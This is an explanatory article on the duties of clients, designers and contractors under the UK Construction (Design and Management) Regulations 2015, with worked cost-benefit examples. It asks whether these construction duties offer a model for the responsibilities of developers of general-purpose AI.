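# Client, designer and contractor duties under the UK Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, and whether they fit AI developers

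## What the regulations are and why they divide responsibility

*The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (CDM 2015) are the main law on managing health and safety in building projects in Great Britain. They came into force on 6 April 2015 under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, enforces them on most sites, and breaking them is a criminal offence. They place duties on the client who commissions a project and the people who design it, as well as the firms that build it. This division of duties is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, is in a position somewhat like an architect's. Other firms build the model into their products, and harm may occur later, when the model is being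 used by people the developer does not control.

The client for a building project brings together an architect, engineers, a main building firm and various specialists, most of whom have left by the time the building is in use. Suppose a school builds a sports hall. The architect designs a roof with plastic rooflights that can't bear a person's weight, and the builders put it up without an accident. Eight years later, a maintenance firm that had no part in the project sends a man up to repair a gutter, and he steps on a rooflight and falls through.

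His employer owes him a duty, and should have given him boards to stand on, a harness and some training. But the employer cannot move the gutter or strengthen the rooflight, and may not know which panels are fragile. The cheapest precaution was to specify a safer gutter position or a stronger rooflight in the design, and the architect who could have done so never employed or met him. The 1974 Act also requires a business to protect people other than its own staff, which could in principle cover the architect's practice. But that duty is general, and leaves open who should look for dangers during design and who should warn the people who will later climb onto the roof. Firms that share a site have a similar problem, since each can look after its own workers and still dig a trench beside another firm's scaffold.

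### From the directive to CDM 2015

CDM 2015 implements a European law, *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992), which covers temporary or mobile construction sites. The directive's preamble states that poor design and planning choices made before work began played a part in more than half of site accidents, though it cites no study for the figure. It also attributes accidents to weak coordination between firms working at the same time or one after another.

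The directive's articles, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text, follow from that diagnosis. When a site has more than one contractor, the client or the client's representative must appoint safety coordinators for the preparation of the project and for the building work. Someone must consider prevention while the design can still change, and a file of safety information must be kept for later works. Appointing a coordinator does not relieve the client of responsibility, and employers remain responsible for their own workers. The directive therefore added duties at the earlier stages of a project without removing any from the employers who carry out the work. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, calls the result a "chain of responsibility".

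Member states had until the end of 1993 to comply. Britain's first version, CDM 1994, came into force in March 1995, according to the Health and Safety Executive's timeline. Until then the rules had mostly concerned physical safeguards on site. The Health and Safety Executive's *Consultation on replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* (2014) recounts that many in the industry struggled with the new concepts and responded with paperwork. In 2000/01, 105 construction workers died, the most in more than a decade, and the government called the industry to a summit. The review that followed led to CDM 2007, which was meant to be simpler and incorporated the separate rules on site safeguards.

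The main reason for starting again in 2015 was small sites. Large firms had improved a good deal, and by 2014 two thirds or more of the deaths were happening on sites with fewer than 15 people, where a long and complicated set of rules was least likely to find a reader. (Both revisions also replaced the role that coordinates safety during design, which had twice failed to take hold.)

The explicit duties that CDM 2015 places on every designer are a British addition to the EU directive. The directive makes the client, or a "project supervisor" acting for the client, responsible for considering prevention during design, and other designers have duties only by implication. Government policy at the time was to copy directives out and remove national additions. The Health and Safety Executive's official impact assessment, *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014),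 lists explicit designer duties as the only significant addition that the revision kept. It reports strong industry support for them, which is evidence that the industry found the duties acceptable, but not that they prevented accidents. These duties are the part of CDM 2015 that looks most like a duty on AI developers.

### Who holds the duties, and when

CDM 2015 assigns duties to roles, which it defines by what people do. The table lists the five main roles, the two phases of a project, and the two definitions that determine the law's scope.

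| Term | Meaning | In the sports hall example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Anyone who has a project done for them | The school |
| Designer | Anyone who, in business, prepares or modifies a design, or has someone under their control do so | The architect and the structural engineer |
| Principal designer | The designer whom the client appoints to plan and coordinate safety before and during design work, where there is more than one contractor | The architect's practice |
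| Contractor | Anyone who, in business, carries out, manages or controls construction work | The roofers and the electricians |
| Principal contractor | The contractor whom the client appoints to plan and coordinate safety during building work, where there is more than one contractor | The main building firm |
| Pre-construction phase | Any period of design or preparatory work, including design that goes on after building starts | First sketches to the last redrawn detail |
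| Construction phase | The start of construction work to its completion | Site clearance to the finished hall |
| Construction work | Building, altering, repairing, redecorating and demolishing; high-pressure cleaning; fitting or removing fixed services, computer cabling among them | The build, and later a repaint or a gutter repair |
| Structure | Buildings, and also roads, tunnels, pipelines, earthworks, fixed plant and scaffolds | The hall, its drains and the scaffold around it |

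These definitions cover more people than the job titles suggest. A "design" includes specifications and calculations as well as drawings, so a roofing contractor who swaps one make of rooflight for another has modified a design and is a designer for that change. A householder having work done on their home is also a client, although a contractor normally takes over the client's duties.

The Health and Safety Executive's official guidance, *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), allows one firm to hold several roles at once if it has the skills, knowledge, experience and organisation for each. This is common when one company both designs and builds. The law firm Nabarro warned such companies that hiring a consultant to do the principal designer's work does not transfer the role. The company that accepted the appointment is responsible for the consultant's performance.

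A project ends when its construction phase ends, so the man on the roof repairing the gutter in year eight is working on a new project with its own contractor. The original architect has no role in it. The health and safety file connects the two projects, because it is the record that the first must leave for later ones.

### Hazard, risk and the order of prevention

The designer's main duty concerns "foreseeable risks", and safety law uses "risk" in a particular sense. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written mainly for the regulator's new staff, defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood of that harm combined with how bad it would be. On the sports hall, the hazard is the fragile rooflight above a hard floor, and the risk depends on how often anyone goes up there and how far they would fall. The maintenance firm can make a fall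 less likely by sending people up less often or better equipped, but the architect could have removed the hazard.

British law has a stated preference between those two approaches. The general principles of prevention, which CDM 2015 borrows from regulations of 1999 that cover all workplaces, are to:

1. avoid risks;
2. evaluate any risks that are unavoidable;
3. combat risks at source;
4. adapt the work to the individual, including the design of workplaces and the choice of equipment and methods;
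5. adapt to technical progress;
6. replace dangerous things with safe or safer ones;
7. develop a coherent overall prevention policy;
8. put measures that protect everyone ahead of measures that protect one person;
9. give employees appropriate instructions.

*Managing health and safety in construction* (Baker, 2026), an Institution of Structural Engineers article with the same main title as the HSE guidance, treats the list as a broad order of priority, from designing risk out at the top to telling people about it at the bottom, although the list is not labelled as a ranking. The regulations support the main point, because a designer may reduce or control a risk only where eliminating it is not possible.

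Baker gives the example of a three-storey basement on a cramped city site. Building only two storeys would avoid the deepest digging. If the engineer keeps all three, the permanent floors can also prop the walls, which leaves fewer temporary props to install and remove. Failing that, the engineer can write on the drawing that a certain prop must stay in place until a certain slab has reached full strength. The note takes almost no effort to write, but it works only if the right person reads it and obeys it on the day. Baker argues that most chances to apply the first six principles are gone once work has started on site. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurements, but the reasoning is hard to fault, and it is the practical case for putting duties on people who work at a desk.

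### How much precaution is enough

Any workplace could be made safer with more money or effort, so many duties in CDM 2015 apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase much older than the regulations. The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a civil claim against a mine owner. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, the law required the owner to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal said that proving this meant weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

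The Edwards test is more demanding than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. An ordinary analysis recommends a precaution when its cost, *C*, is less than the value of the harm it should prevent, *B*. Under the Edwards test, the duty holder must take the precaution unless *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *k* is greater than one. Suppose a guard rail costs £12,000 and should prevent harm worth £8,000. An ordinary analysis would reject it, but a safety inspector would very likely expect to see it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

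Nobody has fixed a value for *k*. The Health and Safety Executive says only that the permissible disproportion grows with the size of the risk, and gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it saves five people from bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150. In practice, inspectors rarely do this calculation. They compare a duty holder's measures with recognised good practice, and weigh risk against sacrifice when a case is complex or the technology is too new for good practice to exist.

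The courts' support for the word "gross" is open to doubt. The lawyers Elliott and Appleby point out that the judges in Edwards lacked the evidence to apply their own test, and that the House of Lords did not use the phrase when it considered the same statutory words in Marshall v Gotham (1954). In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a claim over deafness caused by factory noise, Lord Mance called it an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* took the decision to mean that the disproportion need not be gross. However, Marshall and Baker were civil claims under older mining and factory laws, and HSE has kept the stricter test in its guidance. A designer who relied on the looser test would be taking a risk, because HSE is the regulator most likely to prosecute.

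The burden of proof increases the chance. When the offence is a failure to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the defendant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it did everything that standard required. The prosecution must still prove the rest of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. This reversal is unusual in criminal law, and defendants have challenged it. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Proving the offence*, the Court of Appeal upheld the rule in R v Davies (2002) as justified, necessary and proportionate. Hansard records that a minister explained the rule to the Commons in 1975 by saying that the duty itself already requires defendants to consider which precautions are practicable. Under this rule, a designer may have to explain, perhaps years later, why the safer rooflight was not reasonably practicable.

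None of this weighing applies to an absolute duty. If a project will have more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing before construction begins, and difficulty or even impossibility is no defence. The principal contractor's duty to have a safety plan in place before setting up the site is also absolute. The designer's duty to eliminate foreseeable risks, however, is qualified. The regulations use "must" for both kinds, so a reader has to check whether qualifying words follow. Some duties, such as the client's duty to take "reasonable steps" to see that the principal designer complies, use a third form of wording that section 40 does not mention.

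In general, the duties to appoint people and produce documents are absolute, while the duties to make the work safe are qualified. A missing plan is also much easier to prove than a poor design decision. This may partly explain why the first two versions of the regulations produced so much paperwork, although HSE's evaluation of CDM 2007 attributed that version's problems mainly to people misreading or over-interpreting the rules.

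## What designers owe to people they never meet

Regulation 9 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* lists what every designer must do. The first duty, which is absolute, is not to start work on a project unless satisfied that the client knows its own duties. The Health and Safety Executive treats this as a routine matter for an early meeting, and normally expects the principal designer to deal with it on a project that has one. This step matters because the client controls the money, the timetable and the existing site records, and a designer who lacks those will struggle to do the rest of what regulation 9 requires.

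The main duty applies whenever a designer prepares or modifies a design. The designer must eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable, taking account of the general principles of prevention and the site information that the client has to supply. If it is not possible to eliminate a risk, the designer must, so far as is reasonably practicable, reduce it or, if that is not possible, control it through later design work. To the same standard, the designer must tell the principal designer about the remaining risk and make sure that the health and safety file contains appropriate information about it. The designer must also take all reasonable steps to supply, with the design, enough information for the client, other designers and contractors to carry out their duties.

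HSE's guidance illustrates the order with air-conditioning plant on a roof. Moving the plant to ground level eliminates the risk of a fall for the people who install it and those who service it. If the plant has to stay on the roof, the designer can put it inside a rooftop enclosure or place a barrier around the roof. For any risk that the designer cannot eliminate, HSE suggests looking first for a less risky option, such as lighter paving slabs, and then for a layout that keeps people away from the hazard, such as traffic routes with room for barriers. The last step is to give information to whoever manages the work.

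The wording leaves a small gap between the duty to eliminate a risk and the duty to reduce it. A designer must eliminate a risk only so far as is reasonably practicable, but must reduce it only where elimination is "not possible". On a literal reading, a designer who could eliminate a risk only at absurd expense would have to do neither. HSE's guidance applies the duty to reduce wherever elimination is not reasonably practicable, and a court is very unlikely to prefer the literal reading.

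These duties apply from the earliest design work, including concept sketches, competition entries, grant bids and feasibility studies, whether or not the project has planning permission or funding.

### The three protected groups

Regulation 9 protects any person who is:

- carrying out construction work, or liable to be affected by it;
- maintaining or cleaning a structure;
- using a structure designed as a workplace.

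"Construction work" includes demolition, so the people protected include demolition crews who may start work decades after the architect has retired. People "liable to be affected" by the work, such as passers-by and neighbours, are protected too. None of them needs a contract or any other connection with the designer to be protected.

The main group that regulation 9 leaves out is people living in a finished home. Suppose an architect designs a house with a steep, narrow staircase. Regulation 9 requires the architect to think about the joiners who will carry the staircase in and the decorator who will paint the ceiling above it, but not about a child who might fall down it. Other law, such as the Building Regulations, deals with residents' safety. Regulation 9 does protect residents while builders are working around them. On its wording, it also protects them when they clean their own windows,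 since it does not require the person cleaning to be at work.

It is less clear whether the duty covers visitors to a workplace. The regulation protects "any person" using a structure designed as a workplace. A school sports hall is a workplace for its teachers, so the text seems to cover the pupils too. HSE's guidance describes the group more narrowly, as those who use the building "as a workplace", which would leave the pupils out.

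### Who counts as a designer

Architects and engineers are the obvious examples of people who prepare or modify designs. HSE's guidance adds interior designers, chartered surveyors, technicians, engineers who design temporary works, and quantity surveyors, who measure and price the work. Quantity surveyors are included because the legal meaning of "design" covers bills of quantities, the itemised lists of materials and work on which contractors base their prices. An entry that specifies a particular solvent or a heavy type of block can determine what a worker breathes or lifts.

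Tradespeople can be designers too. HSE's *Are you a designer?* gives the example of an electrician who decides the layout and specification of an installation. *Industry guidance for Designers* (2015), published by CITB, the construction industry's training board, also includes any client or contractor who specifies a roof system, decides the size of joists or selects a type of window. A school that insists on a particular rooflight because it is cheap becomes a designer for that choice and must consider the risk of someone falling through it. A householder who does the same at home is not a designer, because the definition covers only people acting in business.

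Public officials are not usually designers under the Regulations. A council officer who explains what the Building Regulations require is not designing anything, and the designer must treat the requirement as a constraint. HSE's guidance makes an exception for officials who ask for features that the law does not require. In its example, an authority that stipulates a flat roof with no edge protection, without any basis in planning law or policy, may have become a designer, with a designer's duties.

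The drawback of so wide a definition is that some people will hold the duty without knowing it.

### Designs made under someone else's control

The head of an architectural practice may draw very little of what the practice produces. CDM 2015 therefore treats a person as having prepared a design if someone under their control prepared it. The rule goes back to *R v Paul Wurth SA* (2000), a Court of Appeal case that followed a fatal accident.

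In April 1997 Paul Wurth SA, a supplier of plant to the steel industry, agreed to design and install machinery at the Port Talbot steelworks that would turn slag, a waste product, into a kind of sand for builders. It employed Fairport Engineering to convert its design into manufacturing and construction drawings. Fairport subcontracted the manufacture of a conveyor to Universal Conveyor, which drew the latching devices that would hold the conveyor up. The drawing did not show the locking pin that the devices needed. Fairport sent it to Paul Wurth for approval, and Paul Wurth commented on it but did not mention the pin. On 8 September 1997 the conveyor fell on Ralph Harrison, who was helping to install it, and killed him.

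Prosecutors charged Paul Wurth under CDM 1994 with failing to ensure that the latching devices were designed with adequate regard to foreseeable risks. The company changed its plea to guilty after the trial judge indicated how he would explain the law to the jury. It was fined £60,000 and ordered to pay £50,000 towards the prosecution's costs. It then appealed.

The appeal depended on the meaning of the word "prepares". CDM 1994 defined a designer as someone who prepared a design or arranged for a person under their control to prepare one. However, the duty to avoid foreseeable risks referred only to a design that the designer "prepares", and the court held that it could not add the words about arranging. In any case, the 1994 rules excluded a firm that had given a job to a second firm and not objected when that firm passed it to a third, as had happened here. The prosecution also argued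 that Paul Wurth had helped to prepare the drawing by approving it. The judges rejected this because preparing a drawing does not ordinarily include approving it, the regulations could have used words such as "adopt" or "approve", and courts should not stretch the words of a criminal offence. They quashed the conviction, although they called the omission of the pin an obvious mistake.

The ruling affected far more than chains of subcontractors. Later that year, the solicitor Rachel Barnes explained in the trade magazine Building that a design firm would not breach the duty if one of its own employees had prepared the design. The Health and Safety Commission, which at the time proposed safety regulations to ministers, believed that employees and other people under someone's control prepared the overwhelming majority of designs. The duty therefore no longer covered most of the work it was meant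 for. *The Construction (Design and Management) (Amendment) Regulations 2000* closed the gap in October by treating a design as the firm's own if it was prepared for the firm by an employee or another person at work under its control. CDM 2015 keeps the rule in slightly different words.

It is doubtful whether the change would have altered the result for Paul Wurth itself. The Commission said it did not intend to make firms answer for design work they subcontract. Barnes thought the wording might do so anyway, because a firm with the power to check a subcontractor's design and order changes might have enough "control" to be prosecuted. However, *What Do Designers Really Have To Do?*, by the designers' group DIOHAS, reprints an HSE statement that designers do not have to exercise safety management functions over subcontract designers, who often have duties of their own.

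CDM 2015 also counts anyone who "modifies" a design as a designer. A firm that redraws a subcontractor's latch is therefore a designer of the latch, while a firm that approves the drawing after a glance may not be. Uncomfortably, this gives the less careful firm the better defence under regulation 9. That firm might still be liable in another role, for example as principal designer.

### Designs made abroad

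British regulators would find it difficult to enforce regulation 9 against an engineering practice in Milan. Regulation 10 addresses this problem for designs prepared or modified outside Great Britain for construction work inside it. The person who commissioned the design must ensure compliance with regulation 9 if they are established in Great Britain. Otherwise, the client for the project must do so.

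Suppose the sports hall's British architect orders the design of the steel frame from the practice in Milan. The architect must then ensure that the design meets regulation 9. If a French building firm with no British base orders it instead, the school must ensure this. The duty is strong because "ensure" is not qualified by "reasonable steps", although the limits within regulation 9 still apply.

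Regulation 10 does not apply to domestic clients. A householder who buys plans directly from an architect overseas has no duty to check them, and the regulation does not give that duty to anyone else. The builder's duties still apply, but nobody may have been responsible for removing risks at the design stage, when it would have been easiest.

### What a designer may leave out

Regulation 9 concerns only "foreseeable" risks, a word that CDM 2015 does not define. Some risks are easy to foresee, such as a person falling from a roof. For harder cases, HSE expects designers to do as much as is reasonable when they prepare the design, and CITB's guidance adds that this depends on current industry knowledge and practice. If an architect specifies a sealant in 2016, and researchers discover in 2030 that its dust damages lungs, the discovery does not make the 2016 decision an offence.

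CDM 1994 required designers to address a matter only to the extent that it was reasonable to expect them to do so "at the time the design is prepared". Regulation 9 has no equivalent phrase, so this limit now depends on HSE's guidance and on the words "foreseeable" and "reasonably practicable", which a court would probably apply to the facts as they stood when the designer made the decision.

The duty also applies only during design, so regulation 9 does not require the architect to go back in 2030 and warn the building's owner about the sealant. Whoever designs the next refurbishment must take the new knowledge into account, but a worker who grinds off the sealant during a small repair before then can rely only on the health and safety file, which may be out of date.

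HSE advises designers that they can usually ignore insignificant risks, and risks from routine construction activities, unless the design makes them worse or significantly alters them. For example, a designer can usually ignore the risk of carrying plasterboard, but should consider it if the architect's wish for a ceiling without joints means carrying unusually large sheets up a spiral staircase. The advice is meant to improve safety as well as save effort, because a contractor who receives forty warnings about ordinary hazards may miss the one about an unstable wall.

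According to the HSE statement that DIOHAS reprints, designers need not choose "the safest form of construction", give up attractive features such as atria, or place safety above aesthetics. But they should satisfy themselves that there is at least one safe way to build what they have drawn.

This is hard to reconcile with the gross disproportion test, under which a designer may reject a safer option only if the sacrifice is far greater than the benefit. The loss of a beautiful atrium may count as part of the sacrifice, since HSE's guidance lists appearance among the factors designers consider alongside safety, as well as cost, fitness for purpose and environmental impact. But the guidance gives no method for weighing appearance against a small risk of death, and a designer who relied on the reassurance alone would have a weak defence.

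### The roof plant in figures

Where money is the only sacrifice, the designer can at least do the sum. Take HSE's air-conditioning plant again, with illustrative figures. Technicians will visit the plant 40 times a year for 20 years, or 800 times in all, and each visit carries a 1 in 200,000 risk of a fatal fall. The expected number of deaths is:

800 × 1/200,000 = 0.004

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing this risk is worth 0.004 × £2,000,000, or £8,000. Putting the plant on the ground would cost an extra £15,000, so a plain comparison of costs and benefits would leave it on the roof. With a disproportion factor of 3, the designer must accept any cost up to £24,000, so the plant has to move to the ground.

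The £2 million is a little below the current official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is the value placed on the lost life, and the rest is financial cost, such as lost output. At that figure, removing the risk is worth £9,056, and a factor of 3 puts the ceiling at about £27,200.

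The factor is much less certain than the value. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis offer only rules of thumb, which go back to evidence HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The rules of thumb are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. For a maintenance technician, the factor is therefore at most 3. This makes no difference in this example, because the move is required at any factor above about 1.7.

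The pipeline industry uses different figures. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends that operators use a factor of 10, unless they have already set their own, and a value of at least about £2.5 million per death. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Those figures would justify spending £100,000 in the roof example. Pipelines differ because one failure can kill many people living nearby, but the comparison shows how much the ceiling depends on the factor. The two ceilings differ almost fourfold, even though the two values for a death differ by only about a tenth.

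| Value of preventing a death | Disproportion factor | Most the designer must spend to remove the roof risk |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million (illustrative) | 1 (plain cost test) | £8,000 |
| £2 million (illustrative) | 3 | £24,000 |
| £2.264 million (HSE, 2025 prices) | 3 | about £27,200 |
| £2.5 million (UKOPA) | 10 | £100,000 |

The 1 in 200,000 is the least certain number. With HSE's value and a factor of 3, moving the plant stops being compulsory once the risk on each visit falls below about 1 in 360,000, and nobody knows the risk on one particular roof that precisely. Smaller adjustments could weaken or strengthen the case for moving the plant. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent a year, which reduces the £9,056 to about £7,800. But the calculation leaves out non-fatal injuries from falls, and HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more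 at £45,600. Any saving from cheaper maintenance access should also be subtracted from the £15,000.

The order in which the designer considers the options can also change the answer. Suppose a £4,000 barrier would prevent three quarters of the deaths. Moving the plant would cost £11,000 more than the barrier and prevent a further 0.001 deaths, worth £2,264. The extra cost is almost five times the extra benefit, so a designer who took the barrier for granted could conclude that moving the plant was not reasonably practicable. Regulation 9 puts elimination first, which suggests that the designer should instead compare moving the plant with leaving the roof unprotected.

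HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a precaution, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. This is sensible, because such an analysis leaves so much room for argument. For many decisions, HSE expects only a simple comparison.

### Made for one building, or sold from a catalogue

CDM 2015 covers the design of a product only if the product is "intended for a particular structure". According to CITB's guidance, a firm that makes a standard rooflight for use in any building is therefore not a designer under the regulations. The architect who picks it from the catalogue is a designer, and must consider the risks of installing and using it. If the architect instead writes a specification for a purpose-made rooflight, and a manufacturer develops that into a detailed design, both are designers.

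The line is drawn here because the catalogue manufacturer does not know whether its rooflight will go above a sports hall or a garden shed, or whether anyone will walk near it, while the architect does. But the manufacturer knows how much weight the panel can bear and how the plastic ages, and the architect may have no way to test either.

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model does not build it for a particular product or user, so it is more like the catalogue manufacturer than the architect. Product law may therefore be a better precedent for its duties than regulation 9.

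The general version of that law is section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers articles and substances for use at work. An "article", as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, means machinery, equipment or appliances for people to use at work, and their components. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies such an article must:

- ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its design and construction make it safe for people at work to set, use, clean and maintain;
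- carry out or arrange whatever testing and examination this requires;
- take the steps necessary to give those they supply adequate information about the intended or tested use, and about the conditions for using, dismantling and disposing of it safely;
- take the steps necessary, so far as is reasonably practicable, to send them revised information if a serious risk later becomes known.

Designers and manufacturers must also carry out or arrange any necessary research to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or minimise them. They may rely on other people's tests and research where that is reasonable. Section 6 also sets similar duties for substances and requires installers to see that the way they install an article does not make it unsafe.

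According to HSE's guidance on product law, section 6 covers a catalogue product only where more specific product safety law does not. Most new machinery comes under separate machinery regulations, and air-conditioning systems that become a permanent part of a building can also come under the rules for construction products. Section 6 still applies to those who distribute or hire out machinery, and to second-hand equipment. A plain plastic rooflight would be hard to describe as equipment for use at work, so its maker would more naturally come under the rules for construction products. Even so, section 6 shows most clearly what Parliament expected of people who design things for users they cannot identify.

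| | Regulation 9 of CDM 2015 | Section 6 of the 1974 Act, for articles |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Designers of a structure, or of a product for a particular structure | Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers |
| Who has protection | People affected by construction work, maintainers, cleaners and users of workplaces | People at work, and the public in the case of fairground equipment |
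| Testing and research | No express duty | Necessary testing, and research by designers and manufacturers |
| Serious risk discovered later | No express duty to warn | Revised information to those supplied |
| Design made abroad | Whoever commissioned it, or the client, must ensure compliance | The importer answers for what the foreign designer or manufacturer did |

Section 6 covers only matters within the duty holder's control, although importers cannot use that limit to escape responsibility for a foreign manufacturer's work. It does not cover dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A court deciding whether an article's design was safe enough must also consider any information or advice that came with it, so a clear warning can count in the manufacturer's favour.

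A supplier can also pass part of its duty to the customer. Suppose a firm sells a cutting machine without a guard, and the buyer undertakes in writing to fit one before anyone uses it. The undertaking relieves the firm of its duty of safe design as far as is reasonable given its terms. The buyer must promise specified steps that are sufficient to make the machine safe, so a general promise to use it responsibly would not be enough. The firm must still test the machine, supply information about it and warn the buyer of serious risks that come to light later. Regulation 9 has no similar provision for architects.

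## The client's duties and the principal designer's coordination

The duties in CDM 2015 begin with the client because the client pays for safer designs. If an architect wants to move air-conditioning plant from a roof to the ground, for example, the client has to agree to pay the extra £15,000. The client controls the money and the timetable, appoints the designers and contractors, and has contractual control of the project, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance. A school that wants its sports hall open by September, on a budget that would suit a smaller hall, has made the site more dangerous before design work starts.

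Most clients know little about building, though. A school may commission one sports hall in thirty years. The regulations therefore leave competent people to manage the work. The client must set up the project so that they can do this, and check that they do.

The client is not always obvious. Suppose a charity raises the money for the hall, the school will own it, and the local council hires the architect. HSE suggests asking who started the project, who decides what to build, where and when, and who appoints the firms. Joint clients can agree in writing that one of them will be the only client under the regulations. The others must still cooperate and pass on any relevant information they hold. If they don't agree on a single client, all of them may have the full set of duties.

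### Arrangements, information and checks

Regulation 4 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* requires the client to make suitable arrangements for managing the project, including enough time and other resources. To be suitable, the arrangements must ensure that the construction work can go ahead, so far as is reasonably practicable, without risk to anyone the project affects, and that workers have toilets, washing facilities and the other basic amenities the regulations list.

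The client must maintain and review these arrangements until the project ends. If bad ground delays the school's foundations by six weeks and the school keeps the original opening date, a timetable that met the duty in January may now breach it by allowing too little time. HSE suggests that clients set milestones for checking progress and safety standards, and that clients with larger projects consider an independent review. It also recommends a written brief that sets out what the building is for, a realistic budget and timetable, and how the client expects others to manage the risks.

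The client must give pre-construction information to every designer and contractor it has appointed or is considering. This covers any relevant information the client has or could reasonably obtain, such as structural drawings, an asbestos survey or the health and safety file from an earlier project. A school, for example, cannot rely on the papers it has on file if a sensible enquiry would have produced more. Bidders need the information because a contractor who discovers asbestos after winning the job will not have allowed for it in the price, and will be tempted to save the money elsewhere.

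Anyone who appoints a designer or contractor must also take reasonable steps to check that the designer or contractor has the skills, knowledge and experience for the job and, if it is an organisation, the organisational capability. HSE recommends looking at a firm's record and asking only about risks that the project is likely to involve. Firms can pay an outside assessor to vouch for them, but the law does not require it, and HSE warns that excessive paperwork distracts people from managing the risks.

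Regulation 4 also makes the client responsible for what the two principal duty holders do, more strictly for some duties than for others. The client must ensure that a construction phase plan, the safety plan for the building work, exists before construction begins, and that the principal designer prepares a health and safety file. If the builders start work without a plan, the school is in breach even if it asked for one twice. For the principal duty holders' other duties, the client need only take reasonable steps to ensure compliance. The school would therefore have a defence if the principal designer never compared the designers' drawings, provided it had taken such steps, for example by asking about design risks at progress meetings and following up the answers.

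### Appointments, and what happens without them

The client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor whenever it has, or should foresee having, more than one contractor. This includes many small jobs, such as one that needs a roofer and an electrician. The client must make both appointments as soon as is practicable, and before construction starts at the latest. A school that appoints its principal designer the day before construction starts has met the deadline, but has probably still broken the duty to appoint as soon as is practicable. HSE advises appointing the principal designer at the concept stage where practicable, when the designers are still deciding the building's basic form.

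A commercial client that fails to appoint a principal designer must carry out the principal designer's duties itself, and the same applies to the principal contractor. This removes any advantage in leaving the post empty. For example, a school that appoints no principal designer in order to save the fee must itself coordinate the architect, the engineers and any other designers on the project, and it has still broken its duty to appoint.

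*CDM 2015 Q&A principal designer appointment* (2015) adds that a client who ends up with the role, whether or not by choice, must have the skills or organisational capability to perform it effectively. Few schools do, so the default rule settles who is responsible but still leaves the roofers with nobody competent checking how the designs fit together.

The position is less clear when a client appoints the wrong firm. Regulation 5 requires "a designer with control over the pre-construction phase". Suppose the school gives the title to a safety consultant who has never designed anything and whom the architect ignores. A prosecutor could argue that the school has not appointed a principal designer and so must carry out the role's duties itself.

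Some clients want to be the principal designer themselves. Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku, three construction researchers, held 14 focus groups with 89 people who had worked under the regulations, and published two papers on the results. The first, *The design coordination role at the pre-construction stage of construction projects* (2021), reports that large infrastructure organisations often name their own engineering director as principal designer and delegate the work to senior engineers. These clients have the expertise that the default rule presupposes.

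### Householders

The rules are less demanding for householders. Earlier British regulations left them out, although the EU directive covers them, and *CDM 20 20 vision* (2021), an industry press release, describes closing that gap as a fundamental reason for the 2015 revision. A domestic client is someone who has work done on their own home, or a family member's, that is not connected with a business. Landlords and housing associations do not qualify, nor does a shopkeeper who lives above the shop and has it refitted.

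Regulation 7 transfers the householder's main duties to the contractor or, if there is more than one, to the principal contractor. The householder can instead agree in writing that the principal designer will take them on. If the householder doesn't appoint a principal designer or principal contractor, the designer in control of the pre-construction phase and the contractor in control of the building work take those roles. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that HSE had originally proposed giving them to the first designer and the first contractor appointed. The final wording is better, since the first designer on a house extension may have drawn only a sketch and have no further part in the project.

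When there is only one contractor, HSE expects the transfer to involve little more than the contractor should be doing anyway. But the duty to allow enough time and resources moves to the builder while the householder still sets the budget. A builder who thinks the price is too low to pay for a proper scaffold can only negotiate, refuse the job or bear the cost. The transfer can also leave a gap, because an architect may finish the drawings a year before the householder looks for a builder. On the wording of regulation 7, nobody seems to hold the client's duties during that year unless the householder has a written agreement with the principal designer.

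### Telling the regulator

Regulation 6 requires the client to notify HSE of larger projects before construction begins. (Rail and nuclear sites have their own regulators.) A project is notifiable if either of these applies to the planned construction work:

- it will last longer than 30 working days and have more than 20 workers on site at the same time at any point;
- it will exceed 500 person-days, where one person working for one day is one person-day.

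Eight people working for 70 days make 560 person-days, so their project is notifiable even though the site never has more than eight workers. Twenty people working for 25 days make exactly 500, which is not enough because the total must exceed 500. A 31-day job with five workers on 30 days and 25 on the other is notifiable, although it totals only 175 person-days. Weekends count if anyone works on them. If a project grows past the threshold after it has started, the client must notify HSE then.

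Construction Management's *CDM 2015 consultation* reported HSE's estimate that the new threshold would cut notices from 115,000 a year to 55,000. That saves paperwork, but it also means HSE hears about fewer small sites, whose safety was the main reason for the 2015 revision. A site with 14 workers, for example, is notifiable only if they will all be there for 36 days or more. All the other duties apply whether or not the project is notifiable.

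### What a client can hand over

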